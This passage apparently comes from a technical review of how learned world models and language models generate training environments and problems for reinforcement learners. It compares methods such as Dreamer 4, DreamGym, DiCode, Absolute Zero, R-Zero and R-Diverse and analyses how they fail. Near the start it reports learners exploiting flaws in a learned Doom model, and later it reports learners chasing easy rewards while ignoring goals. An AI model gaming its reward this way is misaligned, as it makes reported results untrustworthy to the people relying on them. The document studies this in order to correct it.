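In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a learner inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The learner found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. With the model at its most predictable setting, the learner survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, about the same as a player acting at random. Making the model's predictions more random made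 these tricks unreliable. At the best setting, the learner averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. With even more randomness, the real score fell.

Hand-written simulators have the same problem, as the box-surfing seekers showed, but programmers can find the faulty rule and change it. In a neural network, the error is spread over billions of parameters, and the usual remedies are to train the network on more data or to limit how far the learner may stray from the training data.

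TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* applies this worry to Genie 4, arguing that an agent trained on inaccurate physics could master problems that exist only in the simulation. This is a columnist's opinion, and nobody has published a measurement that supports or refutes it for Genie 4. One of DeepMind's robotics examples gives some reason for caution. In it, a Gemini model writes a step-by-step plan for a robot, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. Because the captions describe what is supposed to happen next, Genie 4 may show the robot succeeding whether or not the plan would work. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that Gemini also checks whether each step has finished correctly. That could catch a step missing from the video, but it wouldn't show that a real object would have moved the same way.

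### Practice in the model, test in the real game

The clearest way to find out whether a learner has exploited its model is to test it in the environment that the model imitates. In September 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap did this with Dreamer 4, a system that learns to play Minecraft. Its world model learned from about 2,500 hours of human play. The model also learned to predict when a player obtains particular items, and these predictions supplied the reward. The learner practised entirely inside the model before entering the real game.

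Dreamer 4 was the first system to learn from recordings alone how to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, though it reached the earlier steps much more often. Its training, like AlphaStar's, penalised departures from human play. This probably helped keep the learner in situations that the recordings covered and the world model could predict.

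Dreamer 4's result is stronger evidence than SIMA 2's scores in Genie worlds because success was measured in the real game. But it covers only one game, for which people had already recorded thousands of hours of play, and the researchers chose which items to reward. Dreamer 4 shows that a learned model can substitute for an existing environment, which is different from inventing new ones.

*Imagined Autocurricula* comes closer to combining the two. It trains agents only inside a learned model, with a regret-based teacher choosing among the imagined worlds. The agents transfer to held-out levels of procedurally generated games, though these games are much simpler than Minecraft.

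### World models made of text

A language-model agent that uses a web browser or a command line mostly reads and writes text, so its environment can be a language model too. The agent types a command, and the world model writes what the computer would have displayed.

DreamGym, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues introduced in November 2025, trains its world model on recorded interactions and has it reason step by step about what each action would cause. A teacher writes variations on tasks where the learner's attempts have mixed results, following the same logic as the learnability score. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning is possible but resource-intensive, learners trained only on DreamGym's synthetic interactions matched those trained in the real environment. Further training in the real environment improved them again, with far fewer real interactions than usual. On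 WebArena, a set of website tasks that are hard to use for reinforcement learning, DreamGym outperformed the alternatives by more than 30%.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers more kinds of environment with a single model. It simulates tool calls, web search, command lines, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers, with a text description of the screen in place of pixels. The world model f predicts the next observation from the system prompt c, the observations o and the actions a:

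predicted o_{t+1} = f(c, o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_t)

The prompt describes the kind of environment, the available actions and the starting state, such as which software is installed, and can also include an instruction for the simulation. One prompt specifies a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, where a large software package should download normally and then fail to install. Another instruction keeps the answer out of the search results, so the learner has to keep looking. These conditions may be rare in real use, but a teacher could request them as often as the learner needed practice.

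The Qwen Team considers this control more important than any savings on real machines. They report that agents trained against such targeted difficulties surpassed those trained only in real environments, with substantial gains on three established benchmarks of tool use and search. An agent they trained in simulations of 4,000 real environments for OpenClaw also improved on two further benchmarks. Because the benchmarks are separate from the simulator, an agent can't do well on them just by exploiting the simulator's errors. Still, the team evaluated its own system, and the benefit of adding unusual difficulties doesn't show that the simulation is accurate in general.

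Agents may benefit from learning to make predictions as well as from using them. In a second set of experiments, the team trained the agent itself to predict what would happen in its environment before training it to act, and reported better results on seven benchmarks.

None of this removed the need for real environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions, many of which came from working terminals, code sandboxes and virtual machines that the team had to build and run. When a learner types a command unlike any in those recordings, the model's reply is a guess that may be convincing. If people can state a task's rules exactly, a program can calculate the result instead, and language models can now write many of those programs.

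## Can language models write the problems?

A language model can write a training environment as a short program, which an ordinary simulator then runs. The learner may be a separate, initially untrained neural network, or it may be another language model, even a copy of the first, that practises on written problems in mathematics or programming. A language model's gains are harder to interpret because it has already been trained on a great deal of human text.

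### OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

A teacher that selects tasks by learning progress can get stuck on trivial variations. For example, a learner that can collect one piece of wood will make measurable progress on collecting two, then three. OMNI, which Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune proposed in 2023, uses a language model to identify tasks that would be interesting given what the learner can already do. It then favours those on which the learner is also making progress.

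In one experiment, the researchers added many repetitive and extremely hard tasks to Crafter, the game that Craftax extends. OMNI's learner did better than learners trained on tasks sampled uniformly or by learning progress alone. The researchers had added the repetitive tasks themselves, so the experiment suited a method designed to avoid them.

OMNI still needed an existing simulator. OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune introduced in 2024, writes the environments as well:

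1. A language model reads similar tasks from an archive of past successes and failures, then describes a new task in words.
2. A language model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code sets up the world, the reward and a test of success.
3. A further query compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.
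4. The learner trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive.

Versions without the archive or without the check on whether tasks were interesting produced a narrower range of tasks. One measure was ANNECS, POET's count of new environments created and solved, with the extra condition that a language model finds them interesting, so a language model helped to evaluate tasks that a language model had written. The longest runs skipped training and assumed the learner would succeed at every task, so they are evidence of varied tasks, not of sustained learning. In shorter runs, simulated robots did learn some of the generated tasks.

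### Dreaming in Code

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* criticises this earlier work for treating each environment as a separate challenge. Its system, DiCode, writes levels that lead towards one difficult target, the full game of Craftax.

DiCode picks a parent level that the learner solves at least half the time but whose existing offspring the learner solves less than a quarter of the time. A language model receives the parent's description and the learner's success rates on the parent and on the full game. It describes a new level, then writes its code, which can change the terrain, the learner's starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. A short trial run screens out code that crashes. The full game always takes up 20% of training, and the rest goes to new and replayed levels.

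In one case, the learner had become good at making iron armour when the level provided workstations and materials nearby. The language model then wrote an offspring level that removed these aids and extended the goal.

Craftax rewards easy actions such as eating and gathering, so learners collected those rewards and ignored the level's goal. The teacher then couldn't tell whether a level was too hard or the learner wasn't attempting it. To fix this, the researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the learner's recent average return in the full game.

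All methods used the same type of learner and two billion simulation steps, with eight runs each.

| Result in unseen Craftax worlds | DiCode | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 48.55 | 41.59 |
| Makes iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reaches the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Makes a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |
| Defeats a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeats a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |

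The 41.59 figure comes from a learner with no curriculum. PLR, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomisation did no better, but they could choose only the random seeds that set the terrain, whereas DiCode could give the learner a sword or weaken its enemies. The comparison therefore mostly measures the benefit of being able to change more of the environment.

The ablations support this reading. When the language model could set only the goal, the average return was 42.82. When it could change everything, with no information about the learner or the parent level, the return was 41.12, about the same as with no curriculum. The main runs used a language model with 235 billion parameters, and smaller ones were worse teachers. The return was 45.88 with an 80-billion-parameter model and 44.38 with a 30-billion-parameter model. The budget of two billion steps doesn't include the language model's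 computation.

DiCode can rearrange Craftax, but it can't add mechanics that the game engine lacks, and each new domain needs a hand-written interface. *The Trinity* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents whose language model stays frozen. One component writes simplified worlds that exercise a particular skill, and the system keeps those of intermediate difficulty. It then improves the software around the model, such as its memory and planning modules. The paper reports an average gain of 26 points on 18 unseen benchmarks, but this measures the whole procedure, not the generated worlds alone.

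### Absolute Zero: problems made from programs

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one language model as both teacher and learner. Every problem involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that adds up the squares of a list, with the input [1, 2, 3] and the output 14. Hiding a different part gives a different kind of problem:

- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
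- Abduction: given the program and the output 14, find an input that produces it. [3, 2, 1] would also be correct.
- Induction: given some inputs and outputs and a short hint, write the program. Further examples, which the learner hasn't seen, test the answer.

For deduction and abduction, the model first reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a different program and input. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, gives different outputs or uses certain risky packages. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key. The model then attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each attempt. The success rate determines the model's reward as teacher, each correct answer earns it a reward as learner, and both rewards update the same network. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

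### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

Most questions can't be settled by running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the learner vote on the answers to mathematics questions. They start with two copies of a language model and alternate between them:

1. The teacher writes questions, and the learner, frozen for now, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label.
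2. The teacher trains for five steps on a reward that is highest when half the answers match the label. Near-copies of other questions in the batch earn less.
3. The teacher writes 8,000 new questions. R-Zero keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.
4. The learner trains on them for 15 steps, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. Then the cycle repeats.

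### What the teacher's reward favours

With p for the learner's success rate, the two rewards are:

Absolute Zero: 0 if p is 0 or 1, otherwise 1 − p

R-Zero, before the penalty for repetition: 1 − 2|p − ½|

R-Zero's teacher gets a reward of 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 when p = 0.5, and 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 when p is either 0 or 1.

| p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
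| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for problems that the learner almost never solves, although they say it favours moderate difficulty. This is less dangerous than it sounds, because a Python check has already confirmed that an answer exists.

In R-Zero, p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, rather than a true success rate, so with ten answers it can't fall below 0.1. If five answers agree on a mistake and the other five are all different, the teacher still earns the full reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that this reward measures only how confused the learner is. In that paper's setting, where agents use tools to examine images, a confusing question may not require a tool.

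Huang and colleagues rely on the filter in step 3 to remove ambiguous questions, which tend to split the votes. The smaller Qwen model averaged 26.34 on general reasoning before training, 26.69 after training without the filter, and 31.15 after training with it.

### Gains on outside benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The average score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best competing model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, averaged 48.6.

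However, that competitor began from the ordinary Qwen model, and Absolute Zero averaged only 46.8 from the same starting point. On mathematics alone, a model trained on 484,000 curated problems scored 45.8, while the best Absolute Zero model of that size scored 39.1. Small differences also mean little, because two of the benchmarks have just 30 questions each, and one more correct answer on either raises its score by 3.3 points.

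According to the *R-Zero* project page, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, and an eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.2 to 54.7. The paper's results table gives final scores of 49.9 and 53.7 instead. Two models based on Meta's Llama gained less, between two and three points.

The abstract also claims a gain of 7.54 points on general reasoning for the smaller Qwen model. This matches an average on the project page, but mathematics makes up a quarter of that average. The paper's table leaves mathematics out and shows a gain of 4.8 points.

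Training the same model on human-labelled problems gave an average mathematics score of about 50.6, less than a point above R-Zero's. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on those problems alone.

### The labels get worse as the questions get harder

Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's labels against answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, against a Gemini model. The table shows the results for the four-billion-parameter model.

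| Round | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The questions were getting harder. Graded against GPT-4o's answers, the learner from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's. A majority vote becomes less reliable on questions that are hard for the voters, and the teacher is rewarded most for writing those questions.

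The two reference models' estimates differ by up to 14 points, so the true accuracy is uncertain, though both show a steep decline. Wrong labels may not fully explain the drop in round 4. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were still correct, as measured with Gemini.

Merging the teacher and learner into one network lowered first-round label accuracy from 71.0% to 63.4%, and performance peaked in that round. Absolute Zero can use one network because Python, not the network, supplies the answers.

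### Other ways to check an answer

Formal mathematics offers a stricter check than Python. In Minimo, which Poesia and colleagues introduced in 2024, one agent proposes conjectures and another tries to prove them in a formal language. Software can check every step of a proof, so a false theorem can't earn a reward unless the checker has a bug. But if the learner finds no proof, the conjecture may be false or just too hard, much as an unsolved level may be impossible or just difficult.

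SPICE, by Liu, Jin and colleagues (October 2025), takes its answers from documents. The teacher reads a passage and writes a question and answer based on it, and the learner must answer without seeing the passage. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) explains that the teacher receives the highest reward when the learner's answers vary by a chosen amount, which indicates suitable difficulty. Liu and colleagues reported average gains of 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning.

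Documents also supply facts that both models may lack. *Dr. Zero* (2026) argues that earlier self-training methods often do poorly on open-domain questions because they lack varied data and tools. It trains a teacher and a learner with a search engine, and reports that the learner matches or beats strong agents trained on curated questions.

A language model can judge answers that no program or passage can check. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the teacher and learner. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where good answers can differ so much in wording that matching them against a label is useless. *RISE* (2026) keeps majority voting for questions about images but adds separate checks on the question and its label.

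| Verifier | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | What the program actually outputs | Pointless problems, or a success test that doesn't match the task description |
| Proof checker | That the conclusion follows from the axioms | Trivial theorems, and true conjectures that nobody has proved |
| Source document | That the answer agrees with the text | Errors in the text, or a question that misreads it |
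| Majority vote | That the learner is consistent | Mistakes the learner makes repeatedly |
| Judging model | That another model approves | The judge's own mistakes, and answers that merely look good |

Running code is the most practical of these where it applies, because it takes little compute and covers a wide range of problems. But it doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to judge that, so even a system with an executable success test may depend on a judge.

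### New skills or old ones?

A language model may already be able to solve many of the benchmark problems, but not reliably. Training on generated problems could then raise its score by making it use successful methods more often, without teaching it anything new.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Models from other families didn't benefit in the same way. One possible reason is that Qwen's original training data included some of the test problems. Most of the evidence for Absolute Zero and R-Zero also comes from Qwen models.

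Yue and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, found in 2025 that reinforcement learning helped language models most when they had one attempt at a problem. Given enough attempts, the same models without that training solved as many problems or more. The study used human-made problems, but models that learn from machine-written problems are updated in much the same way.

The speed of the gains is also suspicious. R-Zero's four-billion model made 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first round, after 15 training steps. In Absolute Zero, training only the learner and leaving the teacher as it was gave 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained from the ordinary Qwen model. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) dispenses with training the teacher altogether. It keeps a frozen generator and changes how often each of its tasks is used:

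probability of task x ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here π₀(x) is how often the generator produces task x, r(x) is how challenging the task is for the current learner, and β controls the strength of the preference. With β = 0.5, the probability of a task with r(x) = 1 relative to one with r(x) = 0 rises about sevenfold.

Other results suggest that the problems themselves matter. In R-Zero, questions from an untrained teacher raised the four-billion-parameter model's mathematics score to 44.4, while one round with a trained teacher raised it to 48.1. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the scores were 51.9 and 53.4. Both conditions used the learner's own votes as labels, so extra practice alone can't easily explain the difference.

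Absolute Zero's problems were all about code, yet the coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on curated coding problems. That comparison is too generous to Absolute Zero, because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that already scored 37.0. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2. But Absolute Zero's final score of 39.1 is close to what the instruction-tuned model scored without any self-play, so some of the gain may be mathematics that a model of this kind can do anyway.

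*BenchEvolver* (2026) compared different mixtures of training tasks. Training a model only on harder coding tasks that it had made itself gave the best results on similar tasks generated by a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, but not on public benchmarks. The model had evidently learned more than its own peculiarities, though the benefit was greatest on tasks of the same style, and the experiment used only two random seeds.

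For language-model learners, much of the early improvement probably comes from abilities they already had, and better problems add less. DiCode is a clearer case of new skill, because its learner began with no knowledge of Craftax, and learners without the generated levels never defeated a gnome warrior in the same number of steps. The language model that wrote those levels, however, had a description of the game and could draw on what it had learned from human text.

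## Why do problem generators stall, degenerate or exploit their own scoring?

R-Zero's smaller model improved for three rounds of self-play but got worse in the fourth. Teachers that choose levels by regret can also stop helping, sometimes for reasons unrelated to poor estimates or wrong answers.

### Levels with nothing left to teach

Minimax regret has a flaw even when the teacher knows the true regret. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the learner can't see which. The correct arm scores 1 and the wrong one −1. If both versions are possible, the learner's safest policy is to pick an arm at random, which scores 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would score 1, so the learner's regret is 1 on both versions. This regret is called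 irreducible because practice can't lower it.

Suppose the task space also contains ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret on these can't exceed 0.9, so a regret-maximising teacher eventually shows only the two T-mazes. The learner may never learn to solve ordinary mazes, although it could do so without getting worse at the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. A learner that solves the ordinary mazes and one that doesn't score the same under minimax regret, because the worst-case regret is 1 either way.

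A teacher that uses the learnability score would favour the T-mazes, just as it would the door that opens at random, but one that follows learning progress should move on to other tasks.

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the teacher shows at equilibrium.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
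3. Set those levels aside and minimise the worst-case regret on the rest, changing only the behaviour that step 2 left free.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

Each round provably leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining ones. The ReMiDi algorithm approximates these rounds with a series of PLR buffers. Each new buffer rejects levels that the learner couldn't tell apart from those in earlier buffers.

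The clearest test is a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1. On some levels the learner can see which lever is correct. On the rest it can't, and all rewards are ten times larger. A random guess on a hidden level earns an average of 10/64 − 630/64, or about −9.7, so its regret relative to the correct lever's reward of 10 is about 19.7. Regret on a visible level can't exceed 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on hidden levels. On those levels, Robust PLR and ReMiDi both found the correct lever about once in 64 tries, the best rate possible by guessing. On visible levels, ReMiDi's learner always chose the correct lever, while Robust PLR's did little better than guess.

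ReMiDi also did better in mazes and with four simulated robots. In the robot tests, the teacher could replace the walking task with one where the robot had to guess a hidden action. A four-legged robot scored 257 on ordinary walking after training with ReMiDi, compared with −50 after PLR.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain irreducible regret and gave the teachers exact regret values. They acknowledge that this stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. Better estimates could therefore make it more common. ReMiDi also requires information about which levels can produce the same observations, which is practical to calculate only in fairly simple worlds.

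### A teacher that is hard to train

PAIRED's teacher is itself a reinforcement learner. Its task is difficult because it receives no reward until it has finished a whole level, and the reward for the same level changes as the learner and the antagonist improve. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways this goes wrong.

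In mazes, the teacher settled too early on a narrow set of designs. In car racing, the teacher kept earning a reward for simple tracks that only the antagonist could drive, so it kept making them. After five million steps, the learner still couldn't drive a simple round track.

The researchers tried two main remedies. An entropy bonus rewards the networks for keeping their choices varied. Behaviour cloning makes the learner imitate the antagonist, which already knows how to drive the track:

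learner's loss = reinforcement learning loss + c × D(antagonist, learner)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two networks assign the same probability to each action and grows as their probabilities move apart. The constant c sets the strength of the imitation. In two-way cloning, the antagonist also imitates the learner.

The table gives average returns on the 20 Formula 1 circuits and the share of unseen mazes solved, for two ways of generating the training mazes.

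| Method | Racing | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0 to 60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| One-way cloning and bonus | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Two-way cloning and bonus | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Robust PLR or ACCEL | 531 (PLR) | 64% (PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus helped in all three domains. Cloning was less reliable, and without the bonus it made PAIRED worse in the 25-block mazes. With the bonus, one-way cloning raised the score there from 45% to 59%, but two-way cloning lowered it to 39%. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the antagonist gains little from copying the learner in these mazes, because the two already perform about equally well. The best combination clearly beat Robust PLR at racing, but no version had a higher average than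 the older methods in mazes.

These results show that a trained teacher can compete with one that replays random levels when its settings are tuned well for each domain. The tuning used three of the 20 circuits and three of the 12 test mazes, so the final scores are not entirely independent of it.

### Learning the wrong odds

A teacher that chooses levels also changes how often the learner meets particular conditions. This can be harmful when the best action depends on something the learner can't see.

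Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, built a small example. The learner passes through a series of rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct on each level, and the learner has no way of finding out which. A correct apple pays 3, a correct banana pays 10, and the apple is correct 70% of the time. The expected returns are:

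always apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

always banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

The learner should eat the banana. But if the curriculum makes the apple correct on 80% of levels, the apple is worth 2.4 and the banana only 2.0, so the learner picks up the habit of eating the apple.

A teacher that follows regret will distort the odds in this way. If the learner always eats the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the teacher shows apple levels. Once the learner switches to apples, its regret on banana levels is 10, so the teacher shows banana levels. In the experiment, PLR kept changing the odds and did worst of the three methods. Domain randomisation used the right odds, but its learner struggled to get through the rooms. The best method used PLR to choose the rooms but drew the correct fruit at the true 70:30 odds.

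Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more experience can't remove. Jiang and colleagues show that when a curriculum distorts the odds of different conditions, the best policy changes only if this uncertainty remains, assuming the curriculum still includes every condition the learner will meet in use. If the learner can work out the hidden fact from what it has seen, the distorted odds don't change the best policy.

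Fixing the odds also prevents the teacher from giving extra practice on rare conditions. The researchers' method, SAMPLR, allows the extra practice and then corrects for the changed odds. They tested it on a racing game with invisible black ice, which covers about 6% of the road on average. At each step, a second simulator copies the state of the car, redraws the ice according to the true odds given what has happened so far, and applies the learner's action. The learner trains on the result.

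| Ice on the test track | Random levels | PLR | PLR with true ice odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR matched the best method under normal conditions and did much better on very icy tracks. PLR showed too little ice, though a teacher looking for difficulty might be expected to show too much. The researchers attribute this to clear tracks allowing higher returns, and therefore higher regret.

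SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any state, as well as the true odds. The odds are known for a dice game, but for a real road someone would have to estimate how common ice is.

### Too much of the same

Regret does not measure whether two levels teach the same thing. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025) report in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* that ACCEL mostly replayed easy and moderate levels on the walking course. Their method, CENIE, adds a preference for levels that lead the learner into unfamiliar situations.

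CENIE keeps a record of the learner's recent states and actions and fits a statistical model to them, a mixture of Gaussian distributions. A level's novelty is

novelty = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t)

where x_t is the state and action at step t, N is the number of steps and p is the density that the model assigns to them. If the density is 0.5 at every step, the novelty is 0.7. If it is 0.01, the novelty is 4.6. CENIE then mixes the replay probabilities based on novelty and regret:

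P = α × P_novelty + (1 − α) × P_regret

On the walking course, adding CENIE raised the share of possible states and actions that PLR's learner visited from 43.4% to 55.3%, and ACCEL's from 42.5% to 47.6%. These percentages are rough because they come from reducing the data to two dimensions and counting occupied cells. Performance on unseen levels is better evidence. PLR with CENIE solved nearly half of the 51-by-51 mazes, compared with less than 10% for PLR alone, and matched or beat the best other method on every racing circuit. Adding CENIE to ACCEL improved performance on most walking courses but not in the large mazes.

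A novelty score can also reward noise. Suppose a maze has a panel that flashes random patterns, with so many possible patterns that each is rare. The model will assign them a low density however long it trains, so the maze will always look new. CENIE selects levels by a weighted sum of their novelty and regret probabilities, so low regret can't exclude such a level. With α = 0.5, a level with a 20% chance of selection by novelty and almost none by regret would still make up about 10% of replays. The mazes, walking courses and racetracks in the experiments contain little noise of this kind, so the good results don't show how well CENIE would handle it.

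Enhanced POET's novelty measure has a related weakness. It compares how walkers rank on each course, so if several walkers are about equally good, their order can differ by chance and make two similar courses look different. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness avoids both problems by requiring learnability as well as novelty. A teacher could do the same by rejecting any level on which students don't improve with practice.

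### The same question in different words

A language model can reword the same problem, so its repetition is harder to detect than a maze generator's. R-Zero penalizes near-copies by comparing only the wording of questions within the same batch. The teacher can therefore avoid the penalty by reusing questions from the previous round, or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same equations.

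*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds instead of the usual three. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to their closest predecessors rose from 71% to 84%, even though a falling repetition penalty suggested that variety was growing.

R-Diverse translates each question into a short program with generic variable names, so that two questions count as similar if they need similar calculations. It also remembers questions from earlier rounds and subtracts an extra penalty from the teacher's reward:

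penalty = 0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

If a question has a similarity of 0.9 to the closest earlier question and an average similarity of 0.45 to earlier questions, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The highest reward for difficulty is 0.5, so the penalty cancels most of it. Old questions also make up 30% of the learner's training set.

| Average mathematics score | Untrained | R-Zero, 3 rounds | R-Zero, 5 rounds | R-Diverse, 5 rounds |
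|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

After five rounds, R-Zero's smaller model had lost nearly all its gains. R-Diverse's smaller model scored only 49.6 without the memory penalty and replay, and 50.5 without the comparison of calculations. Even with the full method, GPT-4o judged 53% of the new questions equivalent to earlier ones.

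Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a second five-round study, *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. Their baseline four-billion-parameter model finished well above its untrained score, at 38.3 against 30.1, but their eight-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, at 39.4 against 38.9. The two studies therefore disagree about which model size suffers more. It's hard to say why, because they used different tests, and Dineen and colleagues marked the learner against the teacher's own answer instead of a majority vote. Both studies found that the teacher became repetitive and that measures of wording didn't detect this.

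In the second study, most of the decline occurred between the first and second rounds. The learner's average agreement with its own most common answer rose from 50% to 86% for the smaller model and from 71% to 92% for the larger one. Most questions had become too easy. By the last round, only 6.4% of the larger teacher's questions were of suitable difficulty.

Dineen and colleagues try to prevent this by barring the teacher from using a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary, reselected for every batch, so that it can't rely on a fixed template. Barring 25% raised the eight-billion-parameter model's average by 4.4 points. The four-billion-parameter model gained one point when 15% was barred and lost 1.8 when 25% was. Making the teacher's word choices more random did not work, because at the settings they tried, the teacher could no longer produce enough valid questions.

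Training the teacher may not always reduce variety. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Chae, Alam and Rastogi found that the model's word choices became less random during Absolute Zero's self-play, but more slowly when they stopped training the teacher. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), however, a teacher that kept training produced more varied arithmetic problems than a set of 6,400 written in advance, even though the prompt for that set specified a wide range of difficulty. The two results are compatible because a model can choose its words more predictably while covering more kinds of problem.

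### Rewards for bad questions

More variety doesn't make the answers correct, and a reward for disagreement still can't separate difficult questions from ambiguous or meaningless ones. In every version Dineen and colleagues tested, the accuracy of the teacher's answers fell, from 56–81% in the first round to roughly 32–39% in the last.

They used GPT-4.1-mini to check the final round's questions of suitable difficulty. The table shows the results for the eight-billion model.

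| | Suitable difficulty | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 510 | 465 | 163 |
| 25% of vocabulary forbidden | 1,408 | 1,112 | 325 |

The restricted teacher produced twice as many questions with correct answers, but these made up a smaller share of the total, 23% instead of 32%. Most of the bad questions were well posed but had the wrong answer.

To remove bad questions, the researchers kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini had reached independently. They then trained a new four-billion-parameter model on each set. The average score rose from 30.1 to 38.2 with the ordinary teacher's questions and to 41.3 with the restricted teacher's. The restricted teacher's more varied questions therefore seem to be better training material even after filtering. But the filtering relies on an outside model, which self-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

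### Has the algorithm failed, or has the task space run out?

A flat progress curve looks the same in both cases. One can tell them apart by changing one part of the system and keeping the rest the same.

| Test | Suggests a failing algorithm | Suggests an exhausted task space |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the learner on levels the teacher didn't choose | Many are of suitable difficulty | Nearly all are mastered or impossible |
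| Change the teacher but not the task space | Progress resumes | Progress stays flat |
| Train a larger or fresh learner on the unsolved levels | It solves them | It fails as well |
| Widen the task space but keep the algorithm | Progress stays flat | Progress resumes |

By the second test, R-Zero's decline was a failure of the algorithm, because R-Diverse started from the same models, could write the same mathematics questions and kept improving through the fifth round. PLR also did worse in the large mazes than its task space allowed, since CENIE improved the results with the same random generator. The original POET came closer to exhausting its task space, because its count of new courses levelled off while Enhanced POET's kept rising with a richer terrain generator.

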